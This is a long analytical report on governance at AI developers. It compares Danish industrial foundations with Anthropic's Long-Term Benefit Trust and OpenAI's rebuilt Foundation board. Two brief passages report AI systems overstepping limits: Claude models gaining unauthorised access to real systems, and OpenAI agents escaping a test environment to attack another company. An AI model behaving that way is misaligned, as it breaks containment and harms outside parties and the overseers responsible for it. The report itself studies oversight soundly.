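Other parts of the arrangement would still work with a broad mission. A charity can invest outside the company it controls, appoint a different chair for each board and require a large majority for a major sale. At an AI developer, the charity's board could also adapt the role of readers' editor by appointing someone to investigate safety complaints from staff and report directly to the board. Full ownership would be harder to copy because a leading AI company needs so much capital.

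## Do companies owned by foundations and purpose trusts get good oversight?

Companies controlled by foundations are, on average, about as profitable as other companies, even though outsiders can rarely remove the people in charge. In Denmark, they tend to do better when few people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's. But most of this research measures commercial success, so it is weak evidence about whether a foundation's directors would put a mission ahead of profit.

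### Who has the votes and who gets the money

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit body that controls an ordinary company. Usually the company's founder sets it up late in life, gives it the shares permanently and instructs its directors, in a charter, to keep the company going. Because it has no owners or members, people sometimes call it a "self-owning" institution (*What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations*, 2023). Such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk (Hansmann and Thomsen, *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, 2018). The German engineering company Bosch, the Guardian and Hershey have similar arrangements.

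Most of these foundations also give money to good causes, but the company often comes first. Under the Hempel Foundation's charter, for example, directors must first secure the future of the Hempel companies, then support charitable work from the profits. OpenAI's business, by contrast, is supposed to serve its charity's mission. A Danish foundation's directors can therefore do much of their job by keeping the company healthy, while the directors of OpenAI's charity may have to hold its business back.

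Voting power often doesn't match share ownership. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but has about 77% of the votes, because its shares carry extra voting rights. At Bosch, a charitable foundation owns more than 90% of the shares but cannot vote them, and a separate partnership, whose members include Bosch's leaders, has nearly all the votes.

The outdoor clothing company Patagonia made a similar split in 2022. The founder's family, the Chouinards, gave all the voting shares (2% of the total) to the Patagonia Purpose Trust and the other 98% to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the dividends on environmental causes. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also has votes without a right to profits, but Anthropic's profits belong to investors and staff. The Chouinards still choose who leads Patagonia's trust, so it is not yet clear how well the trust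 would work without them.

Danish foundation boards mostly choose their own members. Carlsberg's is an exception, because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board. Employees have a legal right to elect a third of a foundation's directors, but they do so at only 21% of the foundations that Hansmann and Thomsen studied.

Money is probably not what makes these directors attentive. From 2007 to 2010, they received an average of about $13,600 a year, a third of what directors of other listed Danish companies earned, and one in ten received nothing. Their average age was 64, so few are likely to have hoped that the seat would lead to a better one.

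### Profit, risk and survival

Hansmann and Thomsen report that foundation-owned Danish companies earned an average return on equity (profit relative to the owners' capital) of 11.4% between 1982 and 1992, compared with 11.3% for family-owned companies and 10.9% for those with many small shareholders. From 2003 to 2008, the foundation-owned companies earned 11.1%, compared with 12.7% for listed companies generally. None of these differences was statistically significant. Economists had good reason to expect poor results from foundation-owned companies, because their controlling boards answer to no shareholders and face no threat of a takeover.

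In a wider comparison across the Nordic countries, Thomsen and Hansmann's *The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies* (2013) found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as other companies, with lower risk and slower growth. Large foundation-owned companies tend to be more profitable than their rivals and small ones less profitable. *The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* (2023) notes that most earlier research covered only the largest.

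*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) reports the most favourable results. It matched listed foundation-owned companies around the world with others of similar size in the same industry, for a sample of 296 companies with data from 2001 to 2020. After adjustment for other differences, the foundation-owned companies' yearly earnings were higher by 2.4 to 2.8% of their assets. Investors also valued them more highly relative to their assets.

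Survival is closer to what the founders wanted. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (*Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with tens of thousands of others between 2003 and 2012. They estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies would last more than 40 years, compared with 10% of the others. The foundation-owned companies also had less debt, which makes a bad year easier to survive.

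Thomsen and colleagues also found some direct evidence of monitoring. In normal years, fewer senior managers left foundation-owned companies than other companies. After a loss-making year, that difference disappeared, and managers were more likely to leave a foundation-owned company than a family-owned one. It may be easier for a foundation board to replace a failing manager than for a family to replace a relative.

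This research is not entirely independent of the foundations it studies. Steen Thomsen, of Copenhagen Business School, is an author of nearly all these studies. Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research on survival, as Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in a correction, and several also funded the international study. This is no reason to dismiss the results, but they would be more convincing if researchers without such funding had repeated them.

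There is less evidence on social and environmental goals. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored about eight percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. This suggests that foundations do not run their companies only for profit. But these ratings depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves, and a company could score well while neglecting a serious danger.

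### Founders rarely give away a failure

A founder who wants a company to last forever must think it is worth preserving, so foundations probably start with better companies than average. A typical founder also waits about 30 years before setting up a foundation. Many competitors have closed by then, so a simple comparison of survival rates is unfair.

Thomsen and colleagues partly dealt with this by looking only at companies that had reached age 30. Of those without a foundation, 80% had disappeared by age 60, compared with 30% of those with one. This is a fairer test, although a founder may still have chosen a foundation because the company was unusually stable.

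Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their study had held their stakes for an average of 44 years, long enough for a head start to fade. This is reasonable, but companies that did badly under a foundation may have closed or been sold before the study began, which would leave mainly those with long histories.

Two other problems may make foundation ownership look better than it is. Foreign buyers often take over Denmark's most profitable listed companies, which then leave the stock exchange and drop out of the comparison. Foundations usually refuse to sell, so their companies stay in it. Foundations also find it hard to raise new capital without losing control, so their companies may invest only in the most promising projects, which produces a high rate of return but less total profit. The slower growth in the Nordic study fits this explanation.

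Denmark's savings banks are a useful test of foundation ownership because no successful founder chose it for them. A 1988 law allowed savings associations to become companies controlled by foundations. Seventeen did so, and only six survived to 2009. Many banks failed in the 2008 financial crisis regardless of who owned them, but the Danish failures show that a controlling foundation is not enough to protect a bank. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that the directors lacked a founder's example to live up to. The law had also required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board, so the foundation directors were largely overseeing themselves.

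### Managerial distance

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) proposed that a foundation oversees its company better when it keeps some distance from the company's managers. Hansmann and Thomsen measured this distance with six yes-or-no questions, giving a company one point for each yes. Their 2018 version renamed the measure and counted outside shareholders only once, which made five the highest possible score. The table shows their results for 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Return on assets is a company's profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything it owns.

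| Question | Share answering yes | Return on assets if yes | Return on assets if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do at most two people sit on both boards? | 41% | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| Does the company have outside shareholders but no stock exchange listing? | 29% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Are its shares listed on a stock exchange? | 13% | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| Does the foundation own more than one company? | 27% | 7.4% | 4.1% |
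| Does the foundation have a separate address? | 24% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Does its charter include a general charitable purpose? | 73% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Companies that scored zero or one had an average return of about 3%, while those that scored five averaged 12.6%. After adjusting for size, age, industry and year, Hansmann and Thomsen found that each extra point was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher, which is a large difference given that the average return was only 5%.

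They suggest several reasons why distance between directors and managers might help. Managers have fewer chances to lobby directors they seldom meet. Directors who did not help make a plan are less attached to it and can more easily admit that it has failed. Having a separate board and office may also lead a foundation's directors to see themselves as the company's owners rather than as colleagues of its managers.

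Too much distance may be harmful, because directors still need to know what is going on. Returns were highest, at 9.4%, where the company's people held some seats on the foundation's board but no more than a quarter, usually one or two. They averaged 4.0% where the overlap was complete and 3.5% where there was none. The 3.5% figure comes from only about eight companies, so it is weak evidence against full separation.

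Each extra point on the score was also associated with about 1.6 times the odds of a change of chief executive in a given year, with some evidence of a stronger effect when profits were poor. Closer oversight would be expected to produce this pattern, but Hansmann and Thomsen could not tell dismissals from retirements.

Success may create distance rather than result from it, since a profitable company can more easily list its shares or pay for a second office. Hansmann and Thomsen tested this possibility using distance scores from 1998. Companies with high scores that year were more profitable five to ten years later, but companies with high profits in 1998 did not go on to have higher scores. This supports their view that distance comes first. However, the link between distance and profitability disappeared when they compared each company only with itself over time. Few companies' scores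 changed much in five years, so that test could easily have missed a real effect.

In their international sample, Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies listed on a stock exchange were less profitable than unlisted ones, but this result is also doubtful. The finding about separate boards is easier to explain, because people are poor judges of their own decisions.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on the Danish scale

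Hansmann and Thomsen designed the 2018 questions for foundations that hold a majority of the votes in an industrial company, so applying them to OpenAI and Anthropic is only illustrative.

OpenAI clearly earns one point, for having outside shareholders. It earns none for separate boards, because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, and none for a listing or for a second company. It is unclear whether the Foundation's office is really separate, or whether making AGI benefit all of humanity counts as a general charitable purpose, so the total is between one and three out of five.

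Anthropic gets one point for separate boards, because the trustees are not directors of the company. It gets another because it has been listed on a stock exchange since its public share sale in November 2026. It gets no points for the trust controlling only one company or for the trust's purpose, which is not to give money to charity. Anthropic scores two or three, depending on its office arrangements.

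The overlap between boards matters more than the totals. In the best-performing Danish group, one or two people typically sat on both boards and the rest sat on only one. At OpenAI, almost everyone sat on both boards when its restructuring closed. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, can judge the company without defending their own decisions, but none of them attends board meetings to hear what managers tell the directors.

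The scale predicts profit, so a high score would not show that either company was keeping to its mission. On some questions, a high score might even be a bad sign. A public share price gives a Danish foundation's directors a regular outside measure of how the company is doing, but at an AI developer it could draw attention away from safety. Separate boards would still be useful whatever the directors were trying to protect.

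### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its control to replace most of Novo Nordisk's board. The company, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy and the diabetes drug Ozempic, had led the market for such drugs but fell behind its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price slumped. *Novo Nordisk Chair Helge Lund and six other board members to step* (Jacobsen, 2025) reported that the company removed its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, in May. Mike Doustdar took over in August.

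The Foundation and the company's board then disagreed about how many directors to replace. According to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*, the board wanted to add a few people with new skills but preserve continuity, while the Foundation wanted more extensive change. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation* reported that the Foundation hoped to speed up the company's restructuring and restore its momentum.

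On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that seven independent directors, including its chair, Helge Lund, would not stand for election at a special shareholders' meeting the next month. Lund said the two sides had been unable to "reach a common understanding". Employees had elected four of the five directors who stayed, and the fifth, Kasim Kutay, ran Novo Holdings, the company that manages the Foundation's investments.

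At the meeting on 14 November, shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair and Cees de Jong as vice chair, along with other new members (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Sørensen was a former Novo Nordisk chief executive and had chaired the Foundation since 2018.

The departing directors had a reasonable argument. The company had changed its chief executive only a few months earlier, and replacing most of the board removed more people who knew its recent history. Other investors also had cause for concern. They owned about 72% of the shares but had less than a quarter of the votes, so they could not block the Foundation's candidates. They relied on independent directors to protect them if their interests diverged from the Foundation's, and all of those directors were leaving at once.

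The Foundation could answer that the old board had been too slow while the company lost ground. But the Foundation had dominated the votes that elected that board, so it shared the responsibility. Nobody could replace the Foundation's directors the way Novo Nordisk's shareholders could replace the company's.

The change also reduced the distance between the two bodies. Sørensen gave up the chair of Novo Holdings but kept the chair of the Foundation, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025). The same person therefore led both the company's board and the body that oversees it, as Mitchell Baker did at Mozilla. One shared director would not lower the score on Hansmann and Thomsen's scale, which counts the people who sit on both boards without accounting for how powerful they are.

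The Foundation got the board it wanted within 24 days of the announcement. It is much harder to tell whether the company is better run as a result, because its sales also depend on drug prices, Eli Lilly's products and research that earlier boards approved. Even a clear recovery or decline would be hard to attribute to the new directors.

OpenAI's board also had full legal power in November 2023, but it could not keep the chief executive it had fired from returning. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had candidates ready and gave notice of the change, and it was replacing directors, not a chief executive whom the staff admired. Novo Nordisk's employees could not have moved the business to a competitor, because it depends on patents and factories. The Foundation also wanted the company to be more successful, as did staff and investors, whereas an AI developer's board that delays a profitable model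 would be asking its staff and investors to accept a loss.

### Danish supervision and foundation staff

Danish law requires industrial foundations to publish annual reports and send audited accounts to the Danish Business Authority, including any deals in which a director has a conflict of interest. This probably discourages directors from enriching themselves, and Hansmann and Thomsen found very few such cases.

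The authority does little to make directors competent. It checks whether a foundation obeys the law and its own charter, but it cannot overrule a business decision. It can replace directors only for gross violations, which do not include poor management or low profits. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case of such a replacement. In rare cases, the authority has lowered directors' fees it considered excessive. Private citizens generally cannot sue over mismanagement.

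Danish evidence gives little reason to expect that more staff would improve oversight. About a third of the foundations had their own chief executive, and the companies owned by those foundations had returns 2.8 percentage points lower than those of similar companies. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that someone who deals with the company full-time may come to take its side. But a foundation's chief executive may also spend most of their time on grants, so the finding does not rule out that OpenAI's directors would benefit from their own lawyer and technical analyst whose only job was to check the company.

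The Novo Nordisk Foundation has more help with oversight than most foundations that own companies. Novo Holdings employs professional investors, and its chief executive sits on Novo Nordisk's board, so the Foundation does not have to rely entirely on the company's managers for information. A charity that controls an AI developer could build a similar team to monitor safety instead of returns.

Denmark has also acted on the problem of overlapping boards. After the bank failures, it dropped the rule that required the banks' foundations to share most of their directors with the banks. It later recommended that other industrial foundations avoid a majority overlap or publicly explain why they have one. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have kept nearly the same people on both boards, but it would have had to publicly explain why.

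## Are Anthropic's trustees better placed to oversee?

Anthropic's trustees are more independent of their company than OpenAI's outside directors are, but they see less of its work and cannot stop a model's release themselves. Their main power is to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its founders and employees gained ways to limit that power.

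### How the trust works

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to hold the company to its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust's Class T stock, now a single share, has no expiry date, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The trust gained its power in stages. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that they could elect a majority within four years in any case. It argued that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as its effects on society grow. The board has since grown to seven seats.

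Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a form of accountability, because the trustees regularly judge one another. But short terms also make it easy for trustees to drop a colleague who asks awkward questions, and a longer fixed term would better protect a lone dissenter.

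The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also give the trustees advance notice of certain actions that could greatly change the business. According to loops, who read the certificate of incorporation in force in early October 2026, these include handing over a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring most of the company's shares.

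A right to notice is weaker than a veto, but some coverage confuses the two. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can block important decisions. Anthropic's own explanation mentions only a right to notice. Trustees who disliked a plan would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or replace the directors.

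Anthropic never intended the trustees to help run the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's IPO filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected them to focus on extreme and long-range risks. They might, for instance, make sure the company's leaders have good reason to test future models for catastrophic dangers instead of rushing to be first to market.

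### Who the trustees are

In late October 2026 the trust had four members and one empty seat. Neil Buddy Shah chairs it. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and joined the trust in July. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October.

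Only Shah remains from the original five trustees. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson left in January, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined that month (Anthropic, 2026). The trust then seems to have had only three members until Bernanke joined, and it had three again from August to October. Each absence or conflict of interest matters more when two of the five seats are empty, though a small group can work well.

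Kahn reported that the August vacancy arose because Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar had been a trustee for about seven months, and there is no sign that he went easy on the company in that time. But his move raises the same problem as the Mozilla directors who became executives, because other trustees now know that they might get a senior job at the company. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before working for Anthropic would largely solve this.

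Anthropic's trustees are paid, so they are not volunteers, but they have no other obvious financial reason to please the company. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it said that trustees, who hold no stake, "are compensated only for their time and service". It also said that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research. His advice may be valuable, but giving it makes him partly a colleague of the people he is supposed to oversee.

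The trust has lost some of its technical expertise. Paul Christiano, one of its first members, now sits on the board of OpenAI's charity. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields in which it wants trustees to have expertise, but none of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

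That criticism is fair but incomplete. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, so he should be able to question a safety test's methods. Trustees also spend much of their effort choosing directors, which requires good judgement of people. But they would struggle to tell whether a director was handling AI risk well without understanding the risk themselves.

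### Which directors has the trust elected?

The trust has elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Jay Kreps, a software executive who resigned in May 2026. Loops concludes, by elimination, that the trust also elected Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors who worked in Donald Trump's first White House.

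The trust has put directors in a position to check the company's safety work. Hastings is the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Both committee members have run or helped run very large organisations, and Narasimhan's industry must prove that its products are safe before selling them. Neither is an AI researcher, so the committee probably depends on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers to interpret technical evidence.

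The trust has the right to elect a majority of the board but has made little use of it. Directors it chose seem to have held all four of its seats only from mid-April, when Narasimhan joined, until Kreps left in May. More than five months later, the trust still had not replaced Kreps. It had elected three of the six remaining directors. The others were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, his sister and the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital.

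The empty seat matters because, under the October certificate, the chief executive breaks ties on the board, as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. If the board split three against three over whether to delay a model, Dario Amodei could decide. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat. They may have wanted to wait for the right person, or for the listing, but appointing a director is the one power they can clearly use without a dispute.

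### What changed with the stock market listing

The founders' 50.1% of the general stockholder vote gives them secure control of the three seats that the trust does not fill. This vote comes from a single share of Class F stock, which the seven co-founders own through a joint company. A majority of them decides how to vote the share. If they cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary voting shares. The founders can keep this power even if they give away nearly all their other stock, but it ends once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

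The board also gained a check on one of the trust's four seats, that of the "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Employees have their own Class E stock, which carries votes on a few such matters but no right to profits.

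The trust's majority on the seven-seat board depends on one seat. The trustees can fill three seats freely, and the founders normally control another three. If the committee and the employees blocked the trust's choice for the seventh, the trustees would have only half the filled seats until they found someone acceptable. The employees could not install their own candidate this way, as far as the published description goes, but they could leave the trust without a majority at a critical time.

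Daniela Amodei, a senior manager at Anthropic, sits on the nominating committee, where she can help decide whether to challenge the trust's choice. Stock exchange rules would usually require such a committee to be independent of management. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes the company a "controlled company", KSL reported.

One reasonable argument for giving Anthropic's employees a vote is that it gives them a more orderly way to object than threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. Many joined Anthropic because they worried about AI's dangers, so they might also use the vote to support the trustees. But many own shares whose value could fall if a new director slowed the company down, so they are not neutral.

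Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That seems right for the designated seat, but it overstates their power over the trust's other three seats, unless the founders can also change the trust's terms.

### Can stockholders override the trustees?

The main objection to the trust is that a large enough majority of stockholders can change its terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe". Morley and colleagues describe three ways of making a major change:

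- The trustees and the stockholders can agree to it.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree to it, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders can make it alone.

The time limit on agreements between trustees and directors is sensible. Otherwise, trustees could elect friendly directors and then agree with them to expand the trust's powers.

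The size of the required supermajority is much harder to establish, because neither Anthropic's explanation nor the designers' account gives a number. Both say that the required majority rises over time, so different figures from different years could both have been correct. Loops found no override in the certificate of incorporation. Under the October certificate, stockholders could convert the trust's special stock into ordinary stock only if the trust consented. Loops therefore thinks the override must be in the trust agreement.

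Anthropic had not published the full trust agreement by 22 October 2026, when Bilanz described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed for its listing with 33 exhibits, which *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) examines. If the trust agreement is among them, it should contain the current threshold. The October certificate also refers to a voting agreement, then unpublished, that may restrict how the trust uses its stock.

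Outsiders cannot tell how secure the trust is without knowing what share of votes is needed to override it. A 60% threshold would make the trust fairly weak, while a 95% threshold would rarely be practical to meet. The trust's security also depends on whose votes count. Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting stock, but a contract could still require their consent.

The listing probably changed who could use the override. Suppose, for illustration, that it requires 75% of the general stockholder vote and that the founders' special share counts. Ordinary stockholders have at most 49.9% of the vote, so they could not override the trustees without the founders. The founders would need about half of the other votes. In that case, the founders would protect the trust from outside investors but would also pose the greatest threat to it.

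This protection would end with the founders' special share. Ordinary stockholders would then hold the general vote and could perhaps reach the supermajority alone. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but that depends on investors not changing the trust's terms. To make a quick takeover harder, Anthropic's board will split at that point into three groups, each serving three-year terms. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's stock passing to someone not bound by the mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose.

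Anthropic defends the failsafe by calling the trust an experiment. It says that such structures are rarely right on the first attempt, and it expects the trustees to agree to most changes. Morley and colleagues add that stockholders need protection against trustees who misuse their power. The raised threshold is supposed to make the trust harder to undo as AI becomes more powerful and the stakes grow.

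There is good reason to allow some way of correcting the trust, since trustees choose their own successors and a foolish or careless group could otherwise stay in charge indefinitely. But stockholders are an odd choice for this role. They are most likely to unite against the trustees when a decision would cost them a great deal of money, which may be when the trustees are doing their job. A court or an independent panel could remove trustees who acted badly without giving that power to people who would profit from it. The Scott Trust shows that an owner can go further, since no outside investor can change its purpose.

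Stockholders might benefit from the override without ever using it, because trustees who know that stockholders can rewrite the rules may avoid decisions that would provoke them. There is no evidence that this has happened, and it would be very hard to detect.

### How the trustees could stop an unsafe release

Suppose Anthropic is two weeks from releasing a model and the trustees think it needs more testing. They could ask for the test results and advise the board to wait. If the directors were evenly divided, the trustees could fill the empty seat with someone who shared their concern. If the directors they had appointed disagreed with them, the trustees could replace those directors, though the nominating committee might send one of the trustees' choices to an employee vote. The new board could then order a delay.

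That process might work, but two weeks is little time to recruit directors, explain the evidence to them and win a vote. It also depends on the trustees hearing about the problem in time. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The trustees' known rights to advance notice concern major changes to the company, so they might learn of such incidents only if they asked or someone chose to tell them.

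The trust is better suited to a problem that develops slowly. If Anthropic's leaders shortened safety tests with each new model, the trustees could gradually choose directors who would insist on longer tests. The Scott Trust has a similar power over the Guardian's editor, but it also approves the budget.

Business partners could make any delay more expensive. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Broadcom supplies the company's computing equipment and offers to lend it money to pay for it. Broadcom has also owned about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock since November. The Harvard chapter on amoral drift warns about such partners, which it calls "superstakeholders". Anthropic now depends less on any one of them because, according to Zinner, it expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales. Directors who wanted to delay a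 model could at least point out that the company would not run out of money.

### Trustees and OpenAI's directors compared

The table compares Anthropic's trustees in late 2026 with the outside directors of OpenAI's charity since the 2025 restructuring.

| Condition | Anthropic's trustees | OpenAI's outside directors |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can request what they reasonably need and receive notice of some major changes, but have no seats on the company's board | Most also sit on the company's board and see its papers |
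| Time | Part-time, with no published hours | Part-time; OpenAI estimated five hours a week in 2024 |
| Expertise | Global health, national security, economics and physics | Mostly business and public service, plus two AI safety researchers |
| Independence | No stake and no seats on the company's board, but one trustee became an executive in 2026 | Most oversee a company board on which they also sit; related companies paid them in 2024 |
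| Motive | Conscience and reputation; must balance the public's interests with stockholders' | Conscience and reputation; must put the mission first when acting for the charity |
| Usable power | Elect four of seven directors, subject to a check on one seat | Appoint all of the company's directors; a committee can halt a release |

The trustees' advantage is their distance from the company. In Denmark, such distance was associated with higher profits. But it also means that trustees hear less about the company. An OpenAI director who sits on the company's board can notice that a safety report is missing from the board papers, while an Anthropic trustee may not know that the report was due. Anthropic could keep its trustees better informed, without merging them with the board, by letting one trustee attend board meetings without a vote, as the Scott Trust's chair does at the Guardian's parent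 company.

It isn't clear that either group has enough time. Shah and Fontaine both run organisations, and the trust's only other known official is an administrative trustee, whose role is limited to keeping the trust under Delaware law. The trustees can ask Anthropic for resources, but that could leave them relying on the company's employees to check the company. They would benefit from having their own lawyer and technical analyst, as OpenAI's board would have in 2023.

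OpenAI's directors also have a stronger legal reason to accept a loss when they act for the charity. Anthropic's trustees have to weigh profit as well as the public's interest, so a trustee could conclude in good faith that a costly delay went too far. And if trustees neglected the public's interest, the company and the stockholders who can enforce the trust might have little reason to complain.

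No known public dispute has yet tested the trustees. This could mean that Anthropic's leaders have listened to them, that the two sides have agreed on everything important, or that the trustees have asked for little. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the Associated Press that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly" (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). Other experts in the article noted that Anthropic has wide freedom to choose how it measures its benefit to society.

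Anthropic has started to report each year on its public benefit. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress in five areas, including technical safety and the sharing of AI's benefits, and ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust. The commentary gives the trustees a regular chance to disagree with the company in public, though in a document the company publishes. They could use it to state how often they met, what information they asked for and whether Anthropic ever refused to provide it.

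## Has OpenAI's board overseen better since it was rebuilt?

OpenAI's current board knows more about AI safety than the one that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has held back some models. But in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked another company, after weeks of warning signs. OpenAI has not said whether the committee had heard about any of those signs.

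### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

The OpenAI Foundation's board has 11 members. Altman is the only one who works for OpenAI, whereas employees held three of the six seats in the autumn of 2023. Only Altman and Adam D'Angelo remain from that board.

The table lists the directors' business ties to OpenAI or its market. Most of the information comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who criticised the restructuring, and the rest from *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of OpenAI's first year under its new structure.

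| Director | Background | Known business tie |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Technology executive | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Owns stakes in several suppliers and partners |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Quora is a large customer; also owns shares in the chip maker Cerebras, a supplier |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
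| David Vélez | Head of the digital bank Nubank | Nubank is a customer |
| Robin Vince | Head of the bank BNY | BNY is a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician and former head of the Gates Foundation | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Worked at OpenAI until 2021 |

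Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board. The other nine directors also govern the company, OpenAI Group, and six of those nine have a current business tie. Most of the company's directors are supposed to be independent, but only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would qualify if customers and business partners did not count as independent.

Some of these ties matter much more than others. A late model would make little difference to a bank the size of BNY, so Vince has no obvious reason to oppose a delay. Taylor's company sells products built on OpenAI's models and might gain from getting a better model sooner.

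Altman has the largest outside interests. *OpenAI Report Card* puts his stakes at more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Roughly $1.7 billion of that is in Helion, a nuclear energy company that has been discussing selling power to OpenAI. Altman and D'Angelo both own shares in Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the restructuring agreements.

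A director who owns shares in a supplier can stay out of the vote on that supplier's contract, but would find it harder to avoid every decision that affects how fast OpenAI grows, and therefore how many chips and how much power it needs.

The overlap between the boards also weakens the Foundation's main legal power, which is to remove the company's directors. If the Foundation's board voted to remove them for neglecting safety, nine of its 11 members would be voting on their own seats. The old board did not have this problem, because it controlled the business directly and owed its duty only to the mission. Directors who sit on both boards must now attend yearly training on their two sets of duties, which the company's chief compliance officer helps deliver. OpenAI has not said whether the Foundation has its own lawyer.

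### What the restructuring agreements require

OpenAI accepted 20 conditions in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the conditions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

The Foundation's Class N stock gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, but it shares the right to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, investors would need about 90% of the remaining shares to approve it.

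Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. But investors could then remove a director with two-thirds of the votes, and they would face no large opposing block. Selling shares to reduce the Foundation's financial dependence on OpenAI would therefore make directors easier to remove.

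When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Everything the Safety and Security Committee decides counts as such a matter, but OpenAI has not publicly explained what else does. A launch date or a testing budget can affect how safe a model is, yet a board could easily treat either as ordinary business. The rule does not explicitly cover lobbying on AI laws.

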